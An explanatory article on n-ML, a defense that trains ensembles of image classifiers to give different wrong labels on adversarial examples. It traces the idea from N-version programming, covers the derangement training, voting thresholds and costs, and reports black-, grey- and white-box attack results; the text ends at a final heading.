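# The n-ML defense: ensembles of classifiers trained to disagree on adversarial examples

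## Adversarial examples and the idea of running several versions

n-ML is a method of defending machine-learning classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets them wrong. The defender trains several neural networks to give the same label to ordinary inputs and different wrong labels to adversarial ones, and then rejects any input on which too few of the networks agree.

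Mahmood Sharif developed the method as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where Lujo Bauer and Nicolas Christin advised him. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter presented it in *n-ML* in December 2019. It is also the last of the four studies in Sharif's 2019 thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*. The other three are about attacks, including printed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. The work was part of a research project Bauer led on securing safety-critical machine learning (SoS-VO, *Spotlight on Lablet Research #16*).

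### Adversarial examples

Sharif uses a photograph of a lion to illustrate the problem. An object-recognition network gave the correct class a probability of 0.99. An attacker then changed the pixels so slightly that a picture of the differences looks almost black, and the same network labelled the photograph a pelican with a probability of 0.97.

Researchers usually cap the size of the change at some value ε. Most tests of n-ML measure this size by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and a few use the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Both norms only approximate what a person would fail to notice. Some changes with a small norm are visible, as Sharif points out, and an attacker can also fool a classifier by rotating an image, which changes pixel values by more than a small ε allows.

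In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the target class. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. The standard way to carry out either is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A network computes a score for every class and gives the label with the highest score, so for a targeted attack one can define a loss as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class. Once the loss falls below zero, the attack has worked. PGD starts from a random point close to the original input and repeats this step, typically 20 to 100 times:

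$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Project}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{Loss}(x_i, c_t))\big)$$

The original input is $x$, the altered version after $i$ steps is $x_i$, and $c_t$ is the target class. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathrm{Loss}$ gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, and $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves. Project pulls the result back whenever it has strayed further than ε from $x$. (Sharif and colleagues print a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would suit a loss that the attacker wants to raise, but their text speaks of minimizing it.)

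An attacker who does not know a network's parameters cannot compute its gradient directly, but they can run PGD on a surrogate model of their own and send the result to the real system. This can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made against one network often fools another that does the same task. The accepted explanation is that such networks have similar gradients, so a change that misleads the surrogate pushes the other network the same way.

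The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and includes them with their correct labels. The goal is robust classification, meaning that the network should still classify the altered lion as a lion. Such a network always gives a label, right or wrong. Detection is an easier goal, since the system only has to flag that something is wrong with the input and may decline to label it. Defenses often reduce benign accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and detectors raise false alarms on such inputs. Attackers have also evaded several detectors they knew about, though often only by making larger changes to the input. n-ML is an unusual detector because the networks that classify the input also detect adversarial examples, by disagreeing about the label.

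### N-version programming

Detection by disagreement comes from software engineering. A designer can guard against a failing chip by installing three identical ones and taking the majority result, because physical faults occur at random. Three copies of one program do not protect against bugs in the same way, because every copy has the same bugs. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the remedy that his group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had worked on since 1975. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among their outputs. If one of three versions has a bug, the other two outvote it.

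The teams may not communicate with each other. A coordinating team answers their questions in writing and keeps the correspondence, so that if two versions share a fault, someone can search the records for how it passed between the teams. The specification can also require the teams to use different algorithms, programming languages or tools.

A system with only two versions has no majority when they disagree, so it can only detect the disagreement and stop safely. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention a pair of programs that Swedish State Railways ran in the Gothenburg area. When the two gave different results, the signals turned red. n-ML's refusal to label a suspect input owes as much to this practice of stopping on disagreement as to majority voting.

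The scheme depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. If the versions all fail on the same inputs, the vote is wrong on one input in a thousand, the same rate as for a single program. Avizienis and his colleagues conjectured that separate programming efforts would make identical faults much rarer.

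Knight and Leveson suspected that people make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem even when they work alone, and in 1986 they published a test of this. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to the experiment. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs, and the experimenters compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

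The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of version $i$, independence implies that more than one version fails on a given input with probability

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

where the first product is the chance that no version fails and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs this comes to about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. The gap amounts to about 100 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

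Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not in limited-precision arithmetic. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Attending different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults that the two researchers first analyzed involved versions from both. The experiment covered one small problem, and the researchers cautioned that the result might not extend to others and did not make N-version programming useless. But the result does undercut any reliability estimate that multiplies the versions' failure rates together. The researchers also observed that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, and that leaving diversity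 in software to chance might not be effective.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and asked each for one program written to the 1986 specification. Twelve failed to deliver the program, nine delivered one that crashed or gave a wrong answer, and the other 48 passed all 200 admission tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems. The main cause was a geometry error in which many agents,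 asked for the smallest circle enclosing three points, computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Most of the gain came from outvoting the programs that failed most often. One program failed 10,469 times by itself, but any two partners without its faults outvote it. The worst trios failed 419 times because at least two of their three members shared the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

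Both experiments drew their inputs at random, which models ordinary use fairly well but attacks poorly. A few hundred bad inputs in a million will seldom trouble ordinary users, but an attacker searches for them and needs to find only one.

### Variants that differ by construction

Security researchers therefore had a reason to want versions whose weaknesses do not overlap at all. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, showed in 2006 how to achieve this for certain kinds of attack. The method mechanically transforms one program into several variants, instead of having separate teams write them. The variants behave alike on normal inputs, but no single attack of a given class can compromise them all at once.

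The simplest example from Cox and colleagues uses memory addresses. Two variants of a server run in disjoint regions of memory, so any address valid in one is invalid in the other, and the system copies each incoming request to both. An ordinary request has the same effect on each. An attack that relies on a fixed memory address must hit an invalid one in at least one variant, where the operating system catches the illegal access, and a monitor then restarts both variants in a clean state. Knowing the layout does not help the attacker, because the protection does not depend on secrecy. Cox and colleagues reduce the argument to two properties. Whenever the variants are all in normal states, those states must correspond to each other, and any input that compromises one variant must push another into a state that the monitor can detect as an alarm. The guarantee does not cover exploits that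 never use a fixed address.

Cox and colleagues, including John Knight of the 1986 experiment, call their approach "fundamentally different" from N-version programming, which offers no assurance that separately written programs lack common flaws. Michael Reiter, the third author of n-ML, had worked with Gao and Song on a related proposal to run different web servers side by side and compare their sequences of system calls. He later designed a variant-based system for web applications in the cloud with Polinsky, Martin and colleagues.

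Sharif and colleagues say that N-version programming inspired n-ML, but they define it broadly enough to include "diversified" programs and cite the N-variant work under the same heading. n-ML does take its vote from Avizienis. An N-variant monitor treats any divergence as an alarm, which would be impractical for neural networks because they sometimes make mistakes on benign inputs too, so some disagreement has to be tolerated. But the way n-ML creates its members is much closer to Cox and colleagues, since one party builds all of them to disagree under a specified class of attack. n-ML has no equivalent of their proof, because an address is either valid or invalid, whereas a trained network behaves as intended on most inputs but may not on the rest. A well-informed attacker can therefore still search for an input on which enough of the members agree.

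### Classifiers that vote

Other researchers had already applied N-version programming to machine learning more literally. Sharif and colleagues discuss three such proposals from 2019. Machida combined different learning algorithms or network architectures, Xu and colleagues varied both the architectures and the training sets, and Zeng and colleagues compared speech-recognition systems from independent developers. The models in all three proposals had standard training, and they share a weakness because adversarial examples transfer between such models whatever their architecture or training data.

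How serious this is depends on the task. Sharif and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made on other networks caused a normally trained network to give the exact label the attacker chose. They strengthened the attack by making each example fool several surrogates at once and still work after small shifts and changes of size. The rate was 98.57% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 43.05% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 20.17% on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). A plain vote would almost certainly fail on CIFAR10, because networks that nearly always give the same wrong label will nearly always vote for it together. The outcome on GTSRB is less certain. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can try all 42, so a success rate of about 20% per label is still high, but that rate is for a single network, and an attack on a vote must fool several at once.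 Sharif and colleagues did not attack a plain voting ensemble for comparison.

Bauer's team explained in a CPS-VO progress report, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), that voting relies on classifiers making mistakes independently, but versions of a classifier tend to make the same ones. The training therefore has to make them "purposefully diverse", they wrote.

Two years before n-ML, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, had taken that step in a different way. Sharif and colleagues do not cite them, but the resemblance is close. Bagnall and colleagues trained five networks jointly to minimize

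$$J = J_e + \lambda J_a$$

where $J_e$ is the usual classification error on clean inputs and $J_a$ is the average agreement between pairs of members on inputs with random noise added. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Their system rejects an input when the members disagree too much about it. No one tells a member which label to give to a noisy input, only that it should differ from the others, and since networks often withstand a little random noise, the training penalizes members even for agreeing on the correct answer.

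On CIFAR10, the ensemble detected 68.1% of the adversarial examples from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner that had full access to the networks. It did worse when the attacker looked for misclassified inputs on which the members also agreed. A simple iterative attack, tuned to balance these two aims, cut detection to 27.1%, and about half of the attacked images were misclassified without being detected. Training on random noise is probably part of the problem. An adversarial change follows the gradient, and teaching networks to disagree about noise in every direction gives little assurance that they will disagree in the few directions an attacker will use.

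n-ML differs on both counts. Its members train on actual adversarial examples, made with PGD against ordinary networks, and the defender decides beforehand which wrong label each member is to give for each target class, by drawing random reorderings of the labels. An image altered to pass for a ship might thus have to come out as a bird from one member and as a truck from another. This asks for more than independence. Two networks that err independently will sometimes hit on the same wrong label by chance, while two members with different assigned labels for a target class cannot both follow their training and still agree.

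## Building and running an n-ML ensemble

### The adversarial training set

The defender first trains a few networks in the normal way and then attacks them. These reference networks supply the adversarial examples used to train the ensemble's members, but are not part of the ensemble themselves. Sharif and colleagues used three reference networks per dataset and ran PGD for 40 steps on every training image, once for every wrong class. The attacks must be targeted because the defender needs to know each example's target class to determine which label each member should return for it.

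They repeated every attack at four perturbation sizes, so that the ensemble would learn to deal with weak attacks as well as strong ones. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the sizes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the MNIST digits, and 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 for the CIFAR10 photographs and the GTSRB traffic signs. For $m$ classes and a training set $D$, the adversarial set $\tilde D$ therefore contains

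$$|\tilde D| = 4\,(m-1)\,|D|$$

images. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, of which the researchers set aside 5,000 for validation. The other 45,000, times nine wrong classes and four sizes, make 1.62 million adversarial examples. GTSRB has only 37,249 images left after a similar split, but each has 42 wrong classes, so its adversarial set comes to about 6.26 million.

A real attacker will make adversarial examples on networks other than these three, and a member that had learned only the quirks of the reference networks would miss them. The researchers therefore made each example against all three networks together, using the techniques an attacker would use to improve transfer. They also put themselves at a disadvantage by building the reference networks and the members from the three least accurate of the six architectures they had tried for each dataset, leaving the better ones for the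 simulated attacker to use as surrogates.

The adversarial set also determines which kind of attack the members learn to handle. For a trial on MNIST with Euclidean (L2) distance, the researchers made a new set with perturbation sizes of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. For face recognition, Sharif trained generator networks to draw patterned eyeglass frames onto photographs of ten people. This takes far more computing than PGD, so instead of covering every wrong class, he picked target classes at random and made about two altered versions of each photograph. That gave 14,646 adversarial examples from 6,449 photographs. The members trained on them had an average benign accuracy of 97.31%, compared with 98.16% for a normal network.

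### Drawing the derangements

Next the defender draws a derangement for each member, which is a reordering of the class labels that leaves no label in its place. Sharif and colleagues give an example for ten classes, numbered 0 to 9:

$$d = [1, 6, 7, 0, 2, 8, 9, 3, 5, 4]$$

A member with this derangement should label an image aimed at class 0 as class 1, an image aimed at class 1 as class 6, and so on. If a label mapped to itself, the defender would be training the member to output the label the attacker wanted.

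The researchers call this kind of training "topology manipulation" because it rearranges which wrong labels lie in which directions from an input. In their example, they altered one copy of a horse photograph so that normal networks classified it as a bird, and another so that normal networks classified it as a ship. A manipulated network labelled the first copy a ship and the second a bird, and still labelled the original a horse.

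A single manipulated network does not protect against an attacker who knows its derangement. In this example, an attacker who wants the network to output "ship" can aim at "bird". The ensemble therefore uses several networks whose derangements each map a given label to a different class, so no two members should give the same answer, whatever class the attacker aims at.

There can be at most $m-1$ such derangements. For a given target class, every member needs a label that differs from the target and from the labels of all other members, and only $m-1$ labels are available. Cyclic shifts reach this limit for any number of classes:

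$$d_k[c] = (c + k) \bmod m, \qquad k = 1, \dots, m-1$$

Member $k$ moves every label up by $k$ places, starting again from 0 after the last class. No label stays put, because $k$ is never a multiple of $m$, the number of classes. Two members never move a label to the same place, because adding different numbers below $m$ to the same label gives different results, even after wrapping around. Sharif and colleagues draw their derangements at random, but a full set always exists because these shifts form one.

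The members of an ensemble cannot all disagree with one another if there are more than $m-1$ of them, so the researchers split larger ensembles into groups of at most $m-1$ and require full disagreement only within each group. Their 18 networks for ten classes form two groups of nine. For the 43 traffic signs, all 18 could have disagreed with one another, but the researchers kept the two groups to save computing time.

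Their formula for the number of possible choices is wrong, though this does not affect the defense. The number of derangements of $m$ labels, written $!m$, is 9 for four classes and 1,334,961 for ten. For $n$ members that all disagree, Sharif and colleagues give

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\,!(m-i+1)$$

For four classes and two members, the formula gives $9 \times 2 = 18$, but listing the cases gives 24. The formula assumes that every derangement leaves two possible partners, but three of the nine swap the labels in two pairs and leave four each. The other six move the labels round in one loop and leave two each, so the total is $3 \times 4 + 6 \times 2 = 24$. Sequence *A000186* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) counts the same arrangements as three-row tables and also gives 24. For nine members and ten classes, the formula gives about $10^{24}$, while OEIS's *A000479* gives about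 $2.75 \times 10^{30}$. The undercount does no harm because the defender needs only one set.

### Training the members

Each member trains on both sets of images. With $c_x$ for the true class of a benign image $x$, and $c_t$ for the target class of an adversarial image $\tilde x$, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,c_x)\in D} \mathrm{Loss}_{ce}(x, c_x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(\tilde x,c_t)\in \tilde D} \mathrm{Loss}_{ce}(\tilde x, d[c_t])$$

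$\mathrm{Loss}_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training a classifier. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label it is being trained to give, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The first term is the average loss on benign images with their true labels, as in normal training. The second is the average loss on adversarial images with the labels that the derangement specifies.

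The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Both terms are averages, so the adversarial set does not get more weight just because it is much larger. Sharif and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, and chose 2 because it gave the highest benign accuracy at low attack success rates.

Each training batch contained equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. Some members trained for slightly longer than normal networks. The traffic-sign members trained without the usual random alterations of training images, which lowered their accuracy on benign images.

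The second term does not include the true class of an adversarial image. This is the main difference from adversarial training, which pushes wrong labels away from each image. An n-ML member should usually give a specified wrong label even when no pixel has changed by more than 2/255. The training therefore deliberately places wrong labels very close to each image, and the defender relies on the members giving different wrong labels there.

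Once the defender has drawn the derangements for an n-ML ensemble, each member can train alone, on a different machine or at a later date, because its loss doesn't involve the other members. The ensemble members of Bagnall and colleagues, by contrast, must be trained jointly.

### The vote

To classify an input, every member labels it, and the ensemble gives the most common label if at least $\tau$ members chose it:

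$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{majority}(C) & \text{if at least } \tau \text{ members gave that label} \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the collection of the $n$ labels. When the ensemble abstains, it marks the input as adversarial. The threshold $\tau$ can be any whole number from $\lceil (n+1)/2 \rceil$, the smallest whole number above half of $n$, to $n$. If the threshold were lower, two labels could both reach it, and if it were higher, no input could get a label. A 9-ML ensemble can therefore require from five to nine votes.

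Suppose nine members use the nine cyclic shifts on CIFAR10, whose classes in order are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. An attacker alters a photograph of a horse so that a surrogate classifies it as a bird, then sends it to the ensemble. If training worked perfectly, the first member labels it a cat, the second a deer, and the rest, in order, a dog, a frog, a horse, a ship, a truck, an airplane and an automobile. Every class except bird gets one vote. The ensemble abstains because it needs five votes for the same class.

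One of those nine votes is for the correct label, but it counts no more than the others, so n-ML detects this attack without recovering the right answer. To have the photograph accepted as a ship at the lowest threshold, the attacker would need four more members to depart from their training and vote "ship", or five more to do the same for "bird" to have it accepted as a bird.

### How well single networks learned their derangements

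Training did not work perfectly in every case. Sharif and colleagues trained 18 members for each dataset and tested them on adversarial versions of new images, with a perturbation size of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. They used the three reference networks to make one batch of adversarial examples and held-out networks, whose architectures were not used in the members' training, to make another. They report the manipulation success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that a member gives the label specified by its derangement, and the targeting success rate, which is the share that it gives the attacker's target class. A good member has a high manipulation rate and a low targeting rate.

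| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy, normal networks | 99.30% | 95.21% | 99.38% |
| Benign accuracy, members | 98.66% | 92.93% | 96.99% |
| Manipulation success, reference networks | 99.98% | 99.98% | 52.86% |
| Manipulation success, held-out networks | 53.23% | 99.99% | 48.26% |
| Targeting success, held-out networks | 6.82% | <0.01% | 1.35% |

On CIFAR10, normal networks nearly always assigned transferred adversarial examples to the target class, while ensemble members almost never did. The members followed their derangements just as well on examples from networks that weren't used in their training. Presumably, the changes that make a photograph pass for a bird are much the same whichever network they were made on, so a member can detect the target class and output a different label.

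On MNIST, the members followed their derangements almost perfectly for adversarial examples from the reference networks but only about half the time for those from held-out networks, which suggests that they had partly learned quirks of the reference networks. On GTSRB, they did so only about half the time in both cases. Adversarial examples transfer poorly between traffic-sign networks, so many of them may contain too weak a signal of the target class for a member to detect.

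A member that does not follow its derangement may still be useful. About half of the GTSRB examples from held-out networks received neither the specified label nor the target label, and the two rates do not show how many of these were classified correctly. If most members give the correct label, the ensemble classifies the image correctly despite the attack, and if they scatter over many wrong labels, it abstains. The danger is that several members will give the same wrong label, and how often this happens cannot be determined from rates for single networks.

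The n-ML ensembles were 0.64 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate on benign inputs than the normal networks in the comparison. Part of this gap is due to the normal networks having better architectures than the ensemble members. Compared with normal networks that have the same architectures as the members, the ensembles lose about 0.3 points on MNIST, 1.9 on CIFAR10 and 1.7 on GTSRB.

### Choosing the threshold and the number of networks

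A higher threshold $\tau$ makes an attack harder, because more members must output the same wrong label. It also makes the ensemble reject more benign inputs, which count as errors when measuring benign accuracy. The defender can change $\tau$ without retraining, whereas adversarial training produces a network with a fixed balance between accuracy and robustness.

At low thresholds, the ensembles were about as accurate as a normal network. At one setting, 9-ML correctly classified 94.50% of benign CIFAR10 images. This was higher than its members' average accuracy, because when one member misclassifies an image, the others often outvote it.

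Requiring unanimity costs much more. If five networks each classify 92.93% of images correctly, and their errors are independent, all five are right on

$$0.9293^5 \approx 69.31\%$$

of images. For nine such networks the figure would be about 52%, and for eighteen about 27%. The real 5-ML ensemble kept 84.82% under unanimity. Its members tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, so those images spoil several votes at once and leave more of the others with a unanimous correct vote.

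Knight and Leveson had found the same problem of shared mistakes in N-version programming, but the effect of these mistakes depends on how many votes the system requires. They reduce accuracy under a simple majority, since five independent networks with this accuracy would produce a correct majority on about 99.7% of images, well above what 5-ML achieved. If the vote must be unanimous, shared mistakes help, because one dissenting member is enough to reject a benign image and members that make the same mistakes disagree less often. An n-ML ensemble with a high threshold therefore works best when its members make the same mistakes on benign images and different ones on adversarial images.

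Adding networks to the ensemble gives the defender finer control over the threshold and the attacker more networks to fool, but it makes the ensemble slower to run. Sharif and colleagues used five or nine networks against attackers who did not know the networks' parameters, and nine or eighteen against attackers who did.

### Running and training costs

An n-ML ensemble is slower than a single network because every member has to process every input. On one Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card, a single network classified a batch of 32 images in 0.15 milliseconds for MNIST digits, 3.72 for CIFAR10 photographs and 0.68 for traffic signs. 5-ML took 1.93, 3.57 and 5.35 times as long, respectively, and 18-ML took 4.73, 12.07 and 16.41 times as long. Even the slowest case, 18-ML on CIFAR10, needs only about 1.4 milliseconds per image, but Sharif warns that a phone with little computing power may struggle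 to run so many networks.

Two rival detectors, LID and NIC, were far slower, taking about 550 to 1,460 times as long as a single network. LID computes statistics on how the data are distributed at each layer of a network. NIC attaches extra classifiers to the layers and checks whether they behave as they do on benign inputs.

Training $n$ members takes about $n$ times as much computation as training one. Each member should need about twice the computation of a normal network for the same number of passes over the benign images, because the added adversarial images double the size of each batch. Sharif says, however, that each member takes no longer to train than a normal network once the adversarial set exists.

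The defender makes the adversarial set only once and uses it for all members. For CIFAR10, this takes about 194 million gradient computations, because each of the 1.62 million examples needs 40 steps and each step needs a gradient from three networks. Normal training of one CIFAR10 network takes 9 million (200 passes over 45,000 images), and training a member takes about 18 million. By this rough count, making the set takes about as much computation as training eleven members.

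### After an abstention

When an ensemble abstains, the system using it gets no answer, and Sharif suggests two ways to proceed. The system can fall back on a slower but more reliable method. For example, if face recognition at a door flags somebody, a guard can check who it is. Alternatively, the system can try again with a new input or an altered version of the old one. A phone, for instance, can prompt its owner to take another picture. Sharif argues that because benign accuracy is high and attacks rarely succeed, the owner will probably get in on a later attempt and an attacker will probably be detected.

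But an attacker can retry too. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 18% of the time, so a system that allows retries also needs to limit them. An abstention would also be enough for some attackers, such as someone who only wants to stop a machine from working or to avoid being recognized by a camera that nobody is watching.

### Why the method needs many classes

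Sharif considers the need for many classes perhaps the most notable weakness of n-ML. With two classes there is only one derangement, which swaps the labels, so all members would have to share it. An attack on an image of class 0 can only target class 1, and the derangement maps class 1 back to class 0, the true label. The second term of the loss then amounts to ordinary adversarial training, and the members learn to agree on adversarial examples. This rules out some common security tasks, including malware detection, where the detectors that Sharif attacks elsewhere in his thesis only decide whether a program is malicious or benign.

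With three classes, the members can disagree, but there is almost no margin for error. Only two derangements disagree everywhere, so in an ensemble of any even size, even if every member follows its training, half vote for the correct label and half for the wrong non-target label. A single member that departs from its training can then give the wrong label a majority. With ten classes and 18 members, each non-target label starts with two votes and needs at least ten, so eight members would have to switch to the same label. Sharif suggests looking for a way to make networks disagree that does not depend on derangements, but leaves this to future work.

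## What the attacks on n-ML found

Sharif and colleagues attacked whole n-ML ensembles on MNIST, CIFAR10 and GTSRB and compared them with three other defenses. n-ML did very well against attackers who did not know its parameters. When attackers did know them, it did about as well as the best of the other defenses, or better. Sharif added a face-recognition test in his thesis, and well-informed attackers succeeded about half the time in that test.

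### How the attacks worked

The researchers tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. A black-box attacker does not know about the defense, and makes adversarial examples on normally trained surrogates in the hope that they transfer. A grey-box attacker knows that the defender uses n-ML but does not know the parameters or the derangements, and trains a surrogate n-ML ensemble with the same architectures but independently drawn derangements. A white-box attacker knows everything and can run PGD on the defender's own ensemble. The researchers left out attacks that query a system many times and learn from its answers, because these are generally weaker than white-box attacks.

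All the attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. The usual untargeted attack pushes an image away from its true class without aiming at another. This would probably fail against n-ML, because the members would give different wrong labels and the ensemble would abstain. The researchers instead ran a targeted attack for every wrong class and counted a success if any of the altered images got enough votes for a wrong label. This gave the attacker nine attempts per image on MNIST and CIFAR10, and 42 on GTSRB. The other defenses faced ordinary untargeted attacks, adapted to each defense.

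Running so many attacks takes a lot of computing, so the researchers used random samples of 1,000 test images from MNIST and 512 each from CIFAR10 and GTSRB. PGD ran for 40 steps. The main results are for the largest changes they allowed to each pixel, which were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10 and GTSRB.

They calculated benign accuracy and attack success at every possible threshold and reported selected results. A 9-ML ensemble has only five possible thresholds and an 18-ML ensemble has nine, so there were few chances for one to look good by luck. But a real defender has to choose the threshold before seeing the attacks.

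### The defenses used for comparison

The first alternative was adversarial training. The researchers trained their own networks for MNIST and GTSRB. Their CIFAR10 network did not match published results, so they used one that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had released and described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

The second was LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how fast the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from an input. On a flat surface this number grows with the square of the distance, and in a solid with the cube, so the rate of growth gives a local number of dimensions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it at each layer of a network with the formula

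$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of the training data. Adversarial examples tend to have higher values, presumably because they lie slightly off the surface on which normal data lie, and a simple classifier can learn to detect the difference. The inventors called their detector a proof of concept and did not tune the attacks to beat it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made on another network. That makes it a weak competitor in the black-box test, where all the attacks come from other networks.

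The third was neural-network invariant checking, or NIC (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It learns from benign inputs which values are normal within each layer of a network, and which patterns in one layer normally lead to which patterns in the next. If classifiers attached to two neighbouring layers label a picture "bat" and then "bird", the picture is probably benign, since bats and birds look alike, but "car" followed by "bird" suggests an attack. NIC detected 11 kinds of attack with over 90% accuracy. On MNIST, attackers with full knowledge of NIC could still evade it, but their changes had to be 1.4 times as large on average and took 1,200 times as long to construct.

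The results reported for both detectors, NIC and LID, were probably too good. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that withstands all changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. If the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs the label given to that input. The search always succeeds because the original image is within range, and the label is right because everything within range is at most ε from the original. NIC's reported results on CIFAR10 therefore imply a classifier with at least 96% accuracy under attack, when the best known classifier had 85% for changes of that size. For LID on MNIST, the figures are 99% and 72%. Tramèr suspects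 that most such detectors look strong because their inventors did not attack them hard enough. Adversarial training has held up much better, so it is the more important comparison for n-ML.

Sharif and colleagues tailored their attacks to each detector. They attacked LID with adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, which earlier work had shown to mislead LID. They attacked NIC by targeting the network and its attached classifiers together, aiming to make them all output the same wrong label.

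### Attackers who do not know of the defense

The main results that the researchers report in figures are as follows.

| Attacker | Dataset | Defense | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | CIFAR10 | 9-ML | 94.50% | 0.00% |
| Black-box | CIFAR10 | Adversarial training | 87.24% | 14.02% |
| Grey-box | GTSRB | 9-ML | 98.30% | 1.56% |
| White-box | MNIST | 18-ML | 95.22% | 1.30% |
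| White-box | MNIST | Adversarial training | 99.25% | 3.70% |
| White-box | GTSRB | 18-ML | 86.01–93.19% | at most 8.20% |

In the black-box setting, n-ML did better than the other defenses on all three datasets. On CIFAR10, attacks on LID and NIC succeeded more than 25% of the time, which put both defenses outside the plotted range. n-ML's results were roughly the same when the attacker made smaller changes to the images, made changes of up to 0.4 on MNIST, or used a single surrogate network.

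CIFAR10 is the most informative of the three datasets for testing transferred adversarial examples, because normal networks gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.57% of them on CIFAR10, compared with 20.17% on GTSRB. If such attacks fail against n-ML on CIFAR10, the defense must be the reason.

The true success rate could be above zero even though there were no successes in 512 images. At a true rate of 0.6%, a sample of this size would contain no successes about 5% of the time, so the result only rules out rates much higher than that. Even 0.6% would be very low for a dataset on which transferred attacks almost always fool a normal network.

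The gap between 0% and 14.02% makes adversarial training look worse than it is. The attack success rate includes every attacked image that gets a wrong label, even if the network also misclassifies the original. The adversarially trained network gets 12.76% of benign images wrong, so the attack probably added only about 1.3 percentage points. In Madry and colleagues' own test, attacks transferred from a normal network reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, from 87.3% to 86.0%. Most of n-ML's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from the low benign accuracy of adversarial training and from n-ML's ability to abstain.

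An abstention counts as a failed attack, but an adversarially trained network always has to give a label. On CIFAR10, the members nearly always followed their derangements, so 9-ML must have rejected nearly every attacked photograph, while the adversarially trained network still classified about 86% of them correctly. Rejection may be enough for a door lock, but a car reading a road sign would be better off with the correct label.

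### Attackers who know of the defense

Grey-box attackers did little better. The 1.56% success rate on GTSRB represents eight of 512 images, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.7% and 3%. None of the other defenses stopped as many attacks at a similar benign accuracy, and n-ML also compared favourably on MNIST and CIFAR10. Changing the attacker's surrogate ensemble to one, five or nine networks made little difference.

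Training a copy of the defense helps so little probably because the attacker must find a change that makes several members of the surrogate ensemble output the same label despite their conflicting derangements. Such a change probably depends on details of those particular networks, and the defender's networks have different parameters and derangements. On GTSRB, the poor transfer between ordinary networks may also explain part of the result.

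### Attackers who know everything

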